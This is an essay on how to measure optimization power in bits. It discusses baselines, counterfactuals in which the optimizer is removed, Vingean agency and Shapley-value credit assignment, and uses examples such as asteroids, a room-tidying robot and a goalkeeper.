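Supposing that no optimizer is present doesn't settle the asteroid's score. Neither the astronomer nor the person who knew only the base rate thought anyone was steering the asteroid, so their probabilities stay at 99 percent and one in a million. (If we treat the asteroid itself as the optimizer and suppose it absent, there is no impact at all, which is a different comparison.) This baseline keeps our knowledge of the optimizer from affecting the score, but the score still depends on what else we know.

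Even an asteroid can score as a powerful optimizer if the baseline probabilities leave out enough physics. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action was infinitely intelligent. This principle says that a moving body usually follows the path that minimizes a quantity called the action. The commenter could not work out how several bodies would move under one another's gravity, but the path they took always had a smaller action than the best he could think of. This surprised him in the same way as the chess champion Garry Kasparov's brilliant moves. If we spread probability evenly over all imaginable paths and rank them by their action, the asteroid achieves the best of infinitely many. If we instead base the probabilities on the laws of motion, the asteroid scores zero because it takes the path we should have expected.

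Using the best-informed baseline gives the right result for the asteroid, because the astronomer knows more and finds almost no optimization. But we can't always use that baseline.

Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined building a robot to tidy a room that he was extremely confident would otherwise be untidy. He gave "tidy" a baseline probability of 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The commenter stressed that the 11 bits do not come from uncertainty about the robot, and that growing *more* confident about the room would make the robot look like more of an optimizer. With a baseline probability of one in a million, for example, it would score about 20 bits. If he instead discovered that the room had an even chance of being tidy anyway, the robot would score 1 bit.

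This refutes Baker's claim that nothing is an optimizer to someone who knows everything, at least as a claim about Yudkowsky's formula. But if the world is deterministic, complete knowledge allows only scores of zero or infinity. Suppose you know exactly how the room would look without the robot. If it would be tidy, the robot scores zero. If it would be untidy, "tidy" has a baseline probability of zero and the robot's score is infinite. This holds however many outcomes we distinguish and however we rank them, because all the baseline probability lies on a single outcome. We get the moderate scores that we use to compare optimizers only because we don't know what would happen without them, or because we choose to leave some of what we know out of the baseline.

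One of Baker's defenders in the thread further objected that the baseline consists of relevant alternatives, and that if you know the robot tidies the room, the world in which it doesn't is no longer one of them. Someone replied that this would count against using "what would have happened" to define anything. It would count equally against saying that a vaccine prevented an illness, which most people are happy to say even when they are sure the patient had the vaccine.

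It is harder to decide how much of the surroundings a baseline should include. The same objector pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. We can allow for this by giving tacos a lower baseline probability in the desert, but the objector argued that finding the right default distribution is then almost the whole problem. Tacos are rarer in deserts whatever any observer thinks. But suppose a taco van is parked behind the next dune and a hungry traveller doesn't know it's there. Finding a taco takes little optimization relative to a baseline that includes the van and a lot relative to one that includes only what the traveller can see, and both figures are correct for their baselines.

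### Obvious solutions

The baseline can depend on an observer's abilities as well as their information. Yudkowsky thought people said AI had made no progress partly because we give little credit for obvious solutions. A program gets no credit for solving problems we find obvious, and we notice only where it does worse than a person would.

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue can treat it as a single achievement, because once they had written the program they did not have to think about each game. But the program still has to search for good moves in every game it plays. If each win is worth 10 bits against a random-move baseline, a hundred independent wins are worth 1,000 bits. People who know how the program works will usually find the hundred wins no more impressive than writing the program. Yudkowsky considered this a judgment of impressiveness, not of optimization power.

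Yudkowsky's exchange with Toby depends on this distinction. Toby complained that a pleasant song scores fewer bits than a trivial string, which he described as 10 million identical bits, all ones or all zeros. (Yudkowsky's reply calls this the "alternating-bits problem", which would be a different task but also has exactly two solutions, so the score is still 9,999,999 bits.) Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a mind too dim to see the simple solution but able to sing music files easily. The song would be the easy task for that mind. He argued that Toby's own mind had done the work of inventing the short program, without Toby noticing any effort.

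He was right that the score doesn't have to change when a task is harder for one mind than for another. If we count bit strings and treat them all as equally likely, Toby and the singing mind will get the same answer. But equal likelihood is only one possible baseline. Suppose we instead compare a contestant with a typical programmer, who has an even chance of thinking to print the same digit over and over. A string of identical bits is then worth 1 bit, and the song could easily be worth more. Toby's intuition is reasonable for that comparison.

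Altair assesses his friend against this kind of baseline, with a typical person in place of random noise. He thinks that people can imagine such replacements well enough to get meaningful results, and that optimization is "only meaningful relative to some other expectation". For example, his friend might score 3 bits compared with a typical adult and 15 compared with a chimpanzee.

### Vingean agency

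Demski describes a kind of agency that depends more on the observer. He calls it Vingean agency, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than yourself.

Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to achieve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. He can't predict what she will do, because she may know of a better plan, so he can narrow down his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. He understands her purely as something that seeks a goal, much as Yudkowsky understands the friend who is driving him to the airport.

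Bob also has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

Suppose that Bob learns more, or gets better at working out the consequences of what he already knows. As he catches up with Alice, he can predict more of her individual actions, and knowing her goals helps him less. When he can predict all her actions, she has no Vingean agency for Bob, though nothing about her has changed. Demski describes a spectrum between these extremes, with most cases in the middle, where each knows some things that the other doesn't. For example, ants have very little Vingean agency for Demski, because he already understands how they find the food in his house. But he can easily take a more naive view, in which the ants simply find the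 food, and he often does because it saves effort.

He thinks that theorists lose sight of this kind of agency when they study agents from a logically omniscient point of view, that of someone who has already worked out every consequence of what they know. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's start with all the choices an agent would make, including choices between gambles it will never face, and show that utilities can represent these choices. Similar theorems also supply probabilities. But anyone who has the complete list of choices can already predict every decision without considering the agent's goals, so these theorems leave out Vingean agency from the start.

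Omniscience here requires being able to do the calculations as well as having the information. You could have the checkers program's full code and still be unable to predict its next move, because you can't do the calculation in your head. The program then has Vingean agency for you, but not for someone with a computer fast enough to run the code ahead of the game.

Demski suggested, with some hesitation, that Yudkowsky's optimization power might be a way of making Vingean agency precise. The two differ when the observer learns more about the optimizer, although the airport example makes them look similar. Someone who can foresee every move the checkers program will make finds no Vingean agency in it, but should still give it as many bits as anyone else does when comparing it with a player who moves at random. Vingean agency is closer to Yudkowsky's separate test for when it is useful to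 talk about goals, since he accepted that a powerful enough mind wouldn't need to talk about goals even when describing humans.

Altair considers Vingean agency a notable type of optimization process but not the definition of agency. He objects that children are strongly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. This counts against requiring that an agent know more than its observer, but it counts less against requiring only that the observer can predict the agent's results better than its actions. A parent may know that a child will get the biscuits without knowing whether she will climb on a chair, ask her grandmother or wait until everyone has left the kitchen.

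But suppose the parent could foresee every step. The child would then have no Vingean agency from the parent's perspective, yet it is hard to believe that she would stop being an agent. Demski considered counting something as an agent if it has Vingean agency from *some* perspective. The child would then count, because other people cannot foresee what she will do, but too much else might count as well. If an astronomer tells you that the asteroid will hit but not how it will get here, you can predict where it will end up better than you can predict its path, so the asteroid would also count as an agent. To exclude the asteroid, we have to add that the observer must make the prediction by ascribing a goal, as Yudkowsky does with his friend, and not by taking an astronomer's word.

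## What "pushing" adds: the world without the optimizer

To push something is to change where it ends up. If a car would have rolled down the hill anyway, leaning on it made no difference. Likewise, an optimizer has pushed the world into a state it ranks highly only if the world would probably have ended up in a lower-ranked state otherwise. The definition therefore compares the actual world with one that lacks the optimizer. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reprints a summary from LessWrong's wiki that makes this comparison explicit. The quantity to calculate is how improbable it is that a process's goals would be fulfilled "if that process were not present".

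In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky instead supposed that there were no optimization processes at all. This difference matters when two optimizers compete. Suppose a chess champion beats a grandmaster. If we replace both players with people who pick legal moves at random, the champion's side might still win one game in ten, so the victory scores 3.3 bits. If we replace only the champion, the random player might win one game in a billion, so the same victory scores 29.9 bits. (I made up both probabilities, but we would expect the real ones to be far apart too.) The second figure better measures the champion's strength, so it makes more sense to remove one optimizer at a time and leave its rivals in place.

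### Ways of taking an optimizer away

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* lets the default distribution describe what we expect if we don't act or take some default action. One commenter there suggested using a distribution over whatever could be in the optimizer's place. The two approaches can give quite different scores, as in the case of a penalty kick in football.

Suppose the kicker misses the goal one time in ten. Of the shots on target, 40 percent go left, 20 percent go down the middle and 40 percent go right. The goalkeeper stops any shot on target if she is in the right place. She dives left, the ball goes left, and she saves it. How much optimization did she do?

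| What we compare her with | Chance of no goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An empty goal | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| A keeper who stays in the middle | 28% | 1.8 bits |
| A keeper who picks left, middle or right at random | 40% | 1.3 bits |

Comparing a keeper with an empty goal measures the value of having a keeper at all, including the value of a large body near the ball. Comparison with a keeper who stays in the middle measures the value of moving, and comparison with one who picks a direction at random measures the value of choosing the right direction. All three comparisons are reasonable, and the differences between them don't come from any observer's ignorance.

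The score also depends on what we randomize. If we randomize the keeper's muscle contractions instead of her choice of direction, she collapses on the goal line and stops very little. Her actual save then gets a higher score than it did when we compared her with a keeper who dives competently in a random direction. Yudkowsky suggested randomizing at a higher level, by asking how improbably good a plan's expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans. But we still have to decide what counts as a possible plan, just as we had to decide what counts as a possible movement.

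A footnote in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mentions another possible baseline, the state of affairs before we act. This is often easy to observe, but it differs from the world without us because the world can change without our help. If you shovel snow off a path in the morning, the path is clearer than it was before. But if the sun would have melted the snow by noon, your work made no difference to the path in the afternoon. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real effect. If a painting is on a museum wall both before and after a guard's shift, the comparison gives her no credit. But if the painting would have had only a one in eight chance of surviving the night without her, she should be credited with 3 bits of optimization.

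One commenter proposed measuring utility relative to the status quo, which they equated with the outcome of doing nothing. By this measure, someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 should get more credit than someone who already had $1,000,000 and did nothing. That seems right, but the status quo and the outcome of doing nothing are the same only if wealth stays constant without any action. If the second person had instead fought off a fraud to keep the money, their wealth would still be unchanged, but doing nothing would have lost it.

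### The tidying robot

In the previous section, a commenter's room-tidying robot scored 11 bits because the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. This score uses the simplest comparison, between a room with the robot and the same room without it.

The more confident we are that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the higher this score, because we can put less of the result down to luck. If the room might easily have been tidy anyway, finding it tidy is little evidence that the robot changed anything. Each time we halve the probability that it would have been tidy anyway, the score rises by one bit, so a probability of 1 in 4,096 gives 12 bits.

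The robot's average score also depends on how reliable it is. A robot that always works averages 11 bits. If it works only half the time, it averages 5.5 bits, because it scores 11 when it succeeds and zero when it fails. A failure scores zero because it leaves the room untidy, and every possible outcome is at least as good as that.

The commenter concluded that these bits measure a difference between the world and a counterfactual, rather than a resolution of uncertainty as in information theory. Another commenter couldn't see the distinction. If you don't know whether someone will say yes or no, their "yes" gives you one bit of information by ruling out one of two possibilities. The distinction is needed because someone who is certain that the robot will tidy the room learns nothing when it does, but still credits it with 11 bits of optimization.

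The robot's score can be wrong, however, if we are wrong about the room. Suppose a housekeeper tidies it every afternoon without the owner's knowledge. The room would have been tidy by evening anyway, so the robot should score almost nothing for the room's state at that time. The owner's figure of 11 bits comes from a false belief about the world, and he could discover the mistake by leaving the robot off for a day.

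### The asteroid again

A commenter on *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* imagined removing Mini's asteroid and concluded that it does perform optimization, because the collision would not have happened without it. This settles the disagreement between the astronomer, who gave the impact a 99 percent chance, and the person who knew only that one such asteroid in a million hits the Earth. They disagreed because only the astronomer knew the asteroid's orbit, which no longer matters once the asteroid is removed.

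Let's say they both think there was a one in a billion chance that some other asteroid would have struck instead. If we rank an impact above a miss, as before, the possible comparisons give these scores:

| What happens in the comparison | Astronomer's score | Other observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The asteroid does not exist | 29.9 bits | 29.9 bits |
| The asteroid follows its path with nobody steering it | 0.0145 bits | 19.9 bits |
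| A randomly chosen asteroid of the same kind replaces it | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |

Removing the asteroid makes the observers agree, but they agree that a rock is a 30-bit optimizer. By the same reasoning, a loose roof tile that smashes a greenhouse would be an optimizer, as would a landslide that blocks a road. Anything that causes an otherwise unlikely event will score highly if we rank that event at the top. Removal solved the problem that a chess champion's score fell as we learned how good he was, but it also keeps a rock's score high when we can predict its path.

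Removal also doesn't guarantee that observers will agree, because it makes irrelevant only what they know about the thing removed. If the astronomer knows that a second asteroid is following close behind the first, she will think an impact was nearly certain even without the first and give it almost no credit. The other observer, who doesn't know about the second asteroid, will still give the first 29.9 bits.

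One response is to compare the asteroid with one that follows its natural path, since that is all it ever does. The astronomer then gives it nearly zero. But a chess program also only does what its code and circuits make it do, and we don't treat its winning moves as the default. Another commenter on Mini's post suggested a possible difference. When we talk about the effects of a decision-maker, we are asking what would happen if its decisions were different. If we reply that its personality and objectives dictate its decisions, we have begun to treat it as "one of the fixed features of the world". On this view, the program can be a decision-maker, but the asteroid is a fixed feature.

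That is a sensible distinction, but measuring optimization in bits doesn't make it. We could also exclude the asteroid with Yudkowsky's test, because ascribing a goal to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its orbit. The answer then depends on the observer again, because how useful it is to ascribe a goal depends on what else the observer can predict. Comparing the world with and without the optimizer can make the *amount* of optimization independent of how well we understand the optimizer, but it doesn't settle which things should be scored at all.

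### What happens to the bits when we know everything

In a deterministic world, a fully informed observer can give only scores of zero or infinity, because all the baseline probability lies on a single outcome. The score then shows only whether the optimizer improved on what would have happened. A robot that picks one sock off the floor gets the same infinite score as a robot that cleans the whole house, even though the second did more. If physics contains objective chances, a fully informed observer would still have some uncertainty about what would have happened without the robot, though perhaps not much for something like a sock.

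The commenter who proposed the robot noted that we have to avoid probabilities of zero, and called this standard for Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. This is sensible for anyone who might be wrong, but it doesn't fix the measure when an observer is almost certain, because the score then depends on how small a number we choose in place of zero. An observer who assigns 2<sup>−20</sup> gets 20 bits and one who assigns 2<sup>−100</sup> gets 100 bits, even if they are looking at the same sock and neither has any real doubt about where it would have been.

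Another way to get moderate scores is to look at a range of cases. Suppose a hotel has 2,048 rooms, and the manager knows that exactly one guest would have left his room tidy, and knows which one. A robot tidies every room. Scored room by room, the robot gets infinity for 2,047 rooms and zero for the other. But we can also score it on all the rooms together, using the fraction that would have been tidy without it, which is 1 in 2,048. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction gives a score of 11 bits, even though the manager isn't uncertain about any room.

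This makes 11 bits a fact about the hotel and the robot, whatever the manager knows. However, the number depends on which rooms we include. If the tidy guest is staying on a floor with 256 rooms and we count only that floor, the robot scores 8 bits, even though it is no worse at tidying there. We have changed the range of starting conditions, and we can't work out which range to use from facts about the robot.

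So moderate scores come either from what we don't know about a single case or from variation across many cases. Anyone who thinks optimization power shouldn't disappear when we know everything will prefer the second source, and will have to defend their choice of cases.

### Demski's objection

Demski accepts that comparing an agent with a baseline can be useful, but thinks the baseline is artificial. To construct it, we have to forget that the agent exists while keeping the rest of our model of the world unchanged. He suspects that any general procedure for doing this would contain an "agency detector", because we have to identify the agent before we can forget it. If so, we can use the measure to check agents we have already found, but not to find them.

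Forgetting an agent is difficult because knowledge of it is spread over many other beliefs. To forget the robot in my flat, I also have to forget the charging dock in the corner, the noise I heard at lunchtime and the fact that I stopped picking up my clothes the week it arrived. If I forget the robot but keep that last fact, I will expect a much messier room than I would have had if I had never owned a robot. I need a way to decide which of my beliefs are about the robot and which are about the room.

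Removing things one at a time to see whether the room stays untidy can't tell us which of them is the optimizer, because this test picks out everything the result depends on. The room would stay untidy without the robot, but also without the electricity supply or the wardrobe where the clothes go. This is the asteroid problem again. The test only narrows the list of candidates, by ruling out things like the lamp or the chair if the room still gets tidied without them.

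Altair did not find it strange to imagine the world without a known optimizer. He thought people's models of the world let them do this with meaningful results, as when he imagines a typical person in his friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do this, but he was sceptical that there could be a satisfying mathematical version, especially one that doesn't already rely on something else to detect agents.

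Altair also suggested a way to avoid deleting the optimizer. He would calculate how far each trajectory the whole system could follow moves up the ordering, and take the average. A process counts as optimizing to the extent that it exceeds this average. The average includes the optimizer's own trajectory, but there are so many others that it makes little difference. For example, a marble in a bowl moves towards the bottom from wherever we release it. If marbles gain 5 bits on average by doing this, a marble that gains 5 bits doesn't count as optimizing, and we can conclude this without deciding whether it is an agent.

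This works for the robot only if we vary its parts as well as the clothes. If we vary only where the clothes start, the robot tidies the room every time, so it does no better than average and scores about zero. We also have to include arrangements in which the robot's own parts are somewhere else. Almost all of these are scrap that doesn't tidy anything, so the working robot does far better than average. Because we scramble everything in the room together, we no longer have to know in advance that the robot is the agent.

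Altair's method therefore avoids circularity, at least in principle. It still needs a baseline, as he recognized, because we need a measure over all the trajectories before we can average them. And because it scrambles everything, it measures how unusual it is for a room full of matter to tidy itself, rather than what this particular room would have been like if the robot's battery had been flat.

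Demski's objection is a bigger problem for using the measure to discover optimizers in an unfamiliar system than for using it when we already know what we want to measure. A zoologist who weighs a bird in a bag has to know which part is the bag, but this doesn't make the measurement circular.

### Tacos and buttons

The commenter who brought up tacos in Berkeley and in the desert wanted a measure of optimization to reflect how hard a goal is to achieve. For example, suppose you have two buttons, one that gives you the best possible world by your own lights and one that gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet if we count all possible states of the world, the first represents vastly more optimization. Or suppose you want a bottle of water. Picking one up from the table is trivial, but making one out of matter in thermodynamic equilibrium, a uniform soup with no bottles or taps,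 would be enormously difficult.

The buttons look paradoxical because the baseline is every possible world, including all those with no buttons. They are less of a problem if we leave them in place and replace only the person. Someone who presses a button at random has an even chance of getting the better result, so choosing the perfect world is worth 1 bit. Most of that world's improbability is due to whoever built the button, so the person who presses it shouldn't get the credit for it.

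The same approach works for the bottle. Someone waving their arms at random near a table might knock a bottle into their lap once in a thousand tries, so picking it up counts as about 10 bits of optimization. Waving their arms in a uniform soup would take longer than the age of the universe to produce a bottle, so making one from the soup counts as far more bits, as the commenter thought it should.

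For the tacos, imagine that we replace you with someone who wanders at random for an hour. If one wanderer in eight ends up with a taco in Berkeley and one in 4,096 does so in the desert, getting your taco counts as 3 bits of optimization in Berkeley and 12 in the desert. A measure of how hard something is to achieve has to depend on the surroundings, because they make the taco harder to get in the desert. This is why optimization power can depend so heavily on the surroundings, which the commenter found a bit weird.

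The commenter's other objection is that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". How do we know that tacos are less likely to turn up in the desert? We wanted to know what makes some tasks harder than others, but to use the formula we have to put in something very close to the answer, and the formula then only takes its logarithm.

I think this is largely right about where the difficulty is, but it combines two problems. We could find out how often random wanderers find tacos by following some of them. But we also have to choose whether to compare you with random wanderers, and research on deserts wouldn't settle that. If we instead compared you with a typical hungry tourist, who asks for directions, your Berkeley taco would show almost no optimization. The commenter expected there to be some way to talk about a correct default, but thought it would be tricky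 because it depends on both the map and the territory.

### Can an experiment replace the imagination?

The same thread contains a more general worry. We want optimization power to measure how far something moves the world relative to a baseline, but the baseline consists of counterfactuals, and according to one commenter "those live in the mind". If so, measuring optimization against a world without the optimizer is still subjective, because it depends on what we imagine would have happened instead of what we expected to happen.

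The reply was that we can run a controlled experiment instead of imagining other worlds. We set up the messy room, put the robot in and record what happens, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without the robot. Both results are events in the actual world, and anyone can check them.

This is a good reply, but the experiment needs many trials. One trial without the robot will almost certainly end with an untidy room. That shows that the robot makes a difference, but the only baseline estimate it gives is zero. If the true probability of a tidy room is 1 in 2,048, there is a 37 percent chance that 2,048 trials will produce no tidy rooms. We would need about 6,100 trials, all ending untidy, to be 95 percent confident that the probability is no higher than 1 in 2,048. For a 30-bit achievement, we would need about three billion. Shaking up boxes of parts is therefore not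 a practical way to measure the optimization in a Toyota Corolla.

Setting the room up "in the same way" also raises a difficulty. If we could restore every atom, a deterministic room would do the same thing each time, and the scores would again be zero and infinity. In practice, the experimenter puts the clothes in roughly the same places and lets the weather, the visitors and the draughts vary. The figure of 1 in 2,048 depends on that procedure. Anyone who repeats the procedure should get about the same figure whatever they believe, so it is not subjective in the sense of depending on the observer's information. But an experimenter who chose to keep visitors out would probably get a lower figure.

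Some events can't be repeated. We can't run the early twenty-first century again without Elon Musk and see what happens to electric cars. The nearest substitute is to look at similar cases, but we have to decide which cases are similar. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 4,096 new companies becomes as successful as Tesla, but one in 16 does among ambitious manufacturers with very rich founders. Musk's success with Tesla would score 12 bits against the first group and 4 against the second. The same problem arises when people try to give odds on something that has happened only once.

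We can sometimes work out what would have happened without an event even if the event can't be repeated. Nobody can put the same asteroid through the same collision twice, but we can calculate what the Earth would have been like without it for the next few hours, because we have tested the same laws of motion on many other bodies. With Musk, we have no such laws and few good comparisons. The controlled-experiment reply therefore shows that some removal counterfactuals are as testable as anything else in science, but not that all of them are. Mini's most interesting examples, Musk and the Bible, are among the hardest to test.

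### Sums, quantum computers and storms

The parables that open Mini's post explain why removing the optimizer might seem worse the more we know. In one, an American is asked to suppose that two plus two doesn't equal four. He imagines being given two dollars, then two more, and finding that he has the wrong amount. Mini protests that this is a logical contradiction and would break everything. Mini is then asked to suppose that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody has a fast general method. He thinks it sounds cool and starts to imagine it, but an imaginary Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who specializes in quantum computing, protests that it would fundamentally change how reality works. In the parable about the Texas storm, an ancient Greek easily imagines a calm day, but a superintelligence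 can't.

In each case, the person who knows less can imagine the alternative only because they haven't followed its consequences far enough to find a conflict. If that were true of every counterfactual, a perfectly informed observer would find no coherent world without the optimizer, and so would have nothing to compare the actual world with.

But the parables involve different kinds of conflict. No change to the world would make two plus two equal five. Most experts doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly, but nobody has proved that they can't. If they can't, that is a mathematical impossibility we haven't yet established. A day without a storm conflicts only with the combination of the actual laws of physics and the actual state of the atmosphere last week. The superintelligence could easily describe a calm day in Texas by starting with slightly different air.

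Its knowledge does add a longer list of other things that must change, as the weather expert found with the neighbouring states. The same thing happens with the robot. The owner may never have bought one and so learned to fold his clothes, or he may have spent the money on a cleaner. In both cases the room might well be tidy. If instead the robot is there but someone forgot to charge it, the room is a mess. Someone who knows a lot about the household has to ask which case we mean, a question that won't occur to someone who knows little about it.

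One commenter on Mini's post answered that a "what if" question has an understood limit on how far back to go. To answer it, we change one thing and leave alone the other things we would normally consider in that context, which for a finite human could never include the complete chain of causes. Someone who goes back to basic physics, when the person asking obviously didn't want that, has misread the question.

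There are two standard ways to make this limit more precise. The philosopher David Lewis's approach is to pick out, from the possible worlds in which the robot doesn't run, those most similar to the actual world. These typically match our world until shortly before the robot should have started, then differ in some small way, such as a loose wire. The owner's habits and the clothes on the floor stay as they were. We can ignore the world in which he never bought a robot, because it has been different for months and is therefore less similar.

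Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed an approach that uses equations to describe how each thing depends on its causes. Suppose the room ends up tidy if the robot runs or the housekeeper comes. To find out what would have happened without the robot, we set "the robot runs" to false, ignore whatever would normally determine it, and recalculate everything that depends on it. If all we know about the housekeeper is that she has a 1 in 2,048 chance of coming, the probability of a tidy room is 1 in 2,048 and the robot scores 11 bits. If we learn that she stayed at home that day, we should keep this fact when we recalculate. The probability of a tidy room is then zero, so the robot's score is infinite.

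With either approach, even a perfectly informed observer can make sense of the world without the optimizer. But we still have to choose which similarities count most in Lewis's approach, and which variables to include and which causes to override in Pearl's. Neither approach determines whether to keep what we know about the housekeeper when we want a moderate number of bits instead of an infinite one.

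They also help with a case where the first parable does apply, that of the checkers program that never loses. The program's code and the position on the board mathematically determine its move. Asking what would have happened if that same code, working correctly, had chosen a different move is like asking about a world in which two plus two makes five. People on the forum call such questions logical counterfactuals, and Mini listed them among the problems that optimization inherits from probability. We can avoid the contradiction by imagining a physical change instead, such as someone unplugging the program and letting a random player take over, or reaching across the board and moving a different piece.

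The commenter who distinguished decision-makers from fixed features pointed out that a program can nearly always physically do something else, because gamma rays sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory. The commenter also gave the example of a dictator's bodyguards, who have the power to kill him but got the job because they were unlikely to. It may be silly to plan around their disloyalty, but we can still coherently ask what would happen if one of them fired, and we can work out the answer without knowing how likely that is.

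## How credit is divided among causes

Removing one cause shows what difference it made, but most results have several causes. This difficulty underlies Mini's question about whether the Bible or its authors should get the credit. In *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, he added that the same question arises about an imaginary being that everyone believes in.

In these examples, whether something made a difference to the result is a separate question from whether it selected that result over the alternatives.

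### Making a difference and selecting the result

The Bible affected the world, and so did its authors, copyists and printers, but a book can't adjust its text to suit a purpose. One commenter on the post thought of an optimizer as a thing whose decisions are "aimed at optimizing a certain quantity". That standard excludes the book but could include its authors.

We can test whether someone selected a result by imagining that they wanted something else, instead of imagining them gone, and checking whether the result changes to match. If the authors had wanted their readers to rest on Tuesdays, they would have written a different text, and many readers would have done so. If a printer had privately preferred Tuesdays but still printed the text he was given, nothing would have changed, so he didn't select the message, even though his printing made a difference.

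However, the Bible's authors don't get credit for every effect the book had. Each author's score depends on that author's own preference ordering, so if readers fought a war over a verse that its author meant as a plea for peace, the war is an effect of the Bible but adds no bits to the author's score.

The imaginary being gets no credit, because removing something that doesn't exist changes nothing, though removing people's belief in it might change a great deal. The being still does well on Yudkowsky's test of whether talk of goals shortens a description. If believers think it wants them to fast in spring and rest every seventh day, then "they do what they think it wants" is short and predicts much of what they do. But the goal exists only in the believers' heads, and only the believers push the world toward it.

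### Joint and redundant causes

Suppose a town had about a one in a million chance of adopting a custom by itself, so adopting it counts as 20 bits. A and B both want the town to adopt it, and their combined efforts make this certain.

In the first case, A writes a book recommending the custom and B translates it into the local language. Without A there is nothing to translate, and without B nobody can read the book. Removing either one returns the chance to one in a million, so each scores 20 bits, for a total of 40.

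In the second case, A and B write separate books, either of which would have persuaded the town. If we remove A, B's book still persuades everyone, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. The scores add up to zero, even though removing both authors would reduce the optimization by 20 bits.

Other measures of impact have the same problem. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines that Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a charitable project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project needs both donations, so each donor appears to be responsible for all 15 units, which makes 30 in total. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time, so we would still have it if only one of them had done so, and each appears to be responsible for none of it. Dividing each person's score by the number of people involved gives the right total for Alice and Bob, but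 still gives Newton and Leibniz zero.

A commenter on Mini's post replied that credit "does not have to add up to 100%". Each link in a chain is fully responsible for holding the chain together, because the chain would fail without it, so ten links together are 1,000 percent responsible.

Mini asked whether the Bible optimizes or the credit goes to its authors. If both were necessary, both can have full credit, which settles the question as he put it. For example, a traveller who needs a passport and a ticket would lose the whole trip by losing either, so each document can have full credit for the trip even though there is only one trip.

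Adding removal scores together can lead to bad decisions, though. Sempere supposes that Alice and Bob could each have spent their $1,000 on a separate project that does 10 units of good. If each maximizes their own removal score, they will both choose the shared project and together do 15 units of good instead of 20. But if Bob has already paid for his half of the shared project, Alice does the most good by maximizing her removal score, since her money will do 15 units of good there and only 10 elsewhere.

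The commenter's reply fails when either of two causes would be enough on its own. Suppose a lamp hangs from two chains, each strong enough to hold it. If we cut either one, the lamp stays up, so by the commenter's reasoning neither chain is at all responsible for holding it up, even though it would fall if we cut both.

Courts face the same difficulty. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two careless people whose fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. A standard legal test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If a court applies it strictly, neither person is liable.

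Removal scores can divide credit badly even when they add up to the right total. In another of their cases, fish in a pond die if the water contains more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units, and two others pour in 30 each. Removing the first firm would save the fish, but removing either of the others would not, so the first firm gets all the blame, even though it could not have killed the fish alone.

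### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way of dividing the proceeds of joint work. To calculate it, we imagine the causes arriving one at a time, record how much each adds when it arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), which reviews ways of explaining the behaviour of computer systems, gives a formula equivalent to this:

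Sh(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [g(i and the causes before it) − g(the causes before it)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n causes. We can let g be the number of bits by which a group of causes raises the probability of the outcome above its baseline.

When both A and B are necessary, the first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes 20 bits. When either is enough, the first contributes 20 bits and the second nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 10 bits in both cases.

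According to Sempere, four properties determine the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable causes get equal shares, a cause that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares of two separate results can be added together. The third property doesn't follow from the others, though he suggests it might. Dividing the total equally among all the listed causes satisfies the other three but gives a share to causes that add nothing.

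Under the third property, listing irrelevant things doesn't change the shares. Ferey and Dehez imagine three people pushing a car off a mountain while Smith drives too fast on a distant highway. Adding Smith to the list changes nobody's share. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same property to ensure that agents who contribute nothing receive no responsibility.

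Adding a relevant cause does change the shares. Suppose A's translated book also needed a printer, whom we had not listed. With him included, there are six orders of arrival, and only the last person to arrive adds anything. Each of the three comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 20/3, or about 6.7 bits. A's share falls from 10 bits to 6.7, even though she did the same thing. If we list the translator and the printer as one publishing house, A's share returns to 10 bits.

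The shares also depend on what we mean by leaving a cause out. We assumed that without A there would be no translation. If we instead imagine that the same translation turned up without her, it would still have persuaded the town, so B's translation gets all 20 bits and A gets none. We could likewise give the Bible all of its authors' credit by asking what an identical text would have done if nobody had written it.

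Another objection is that Shapley shares give credit for what something could have done. In one of Sempere's examples, an organization has a job that will produce 100 units of value, and three equally qualified applicants have nothing else to do. The organization gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two who aren't hired. This might be a fair way to divide a payment, but it is strange to credit those two when measuring who pushed the world into an improbable state.

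Equal shares also don't reflect who selected the result. American tort law handles a similar problem in two steps, dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to this procedure. We could likewise give A more weight than the printer because she chose the message, but we would have to decide the weights before doing the calculation.

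### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define what it means for one event to have actually caused another, starting with the same kind of equations that Pearl uses for counterfactuals. If 1 means that someone's work is present and 0 means that it is absent, the town's decision is min(A, B) when both are necessary and max(A, B) when either is enough.

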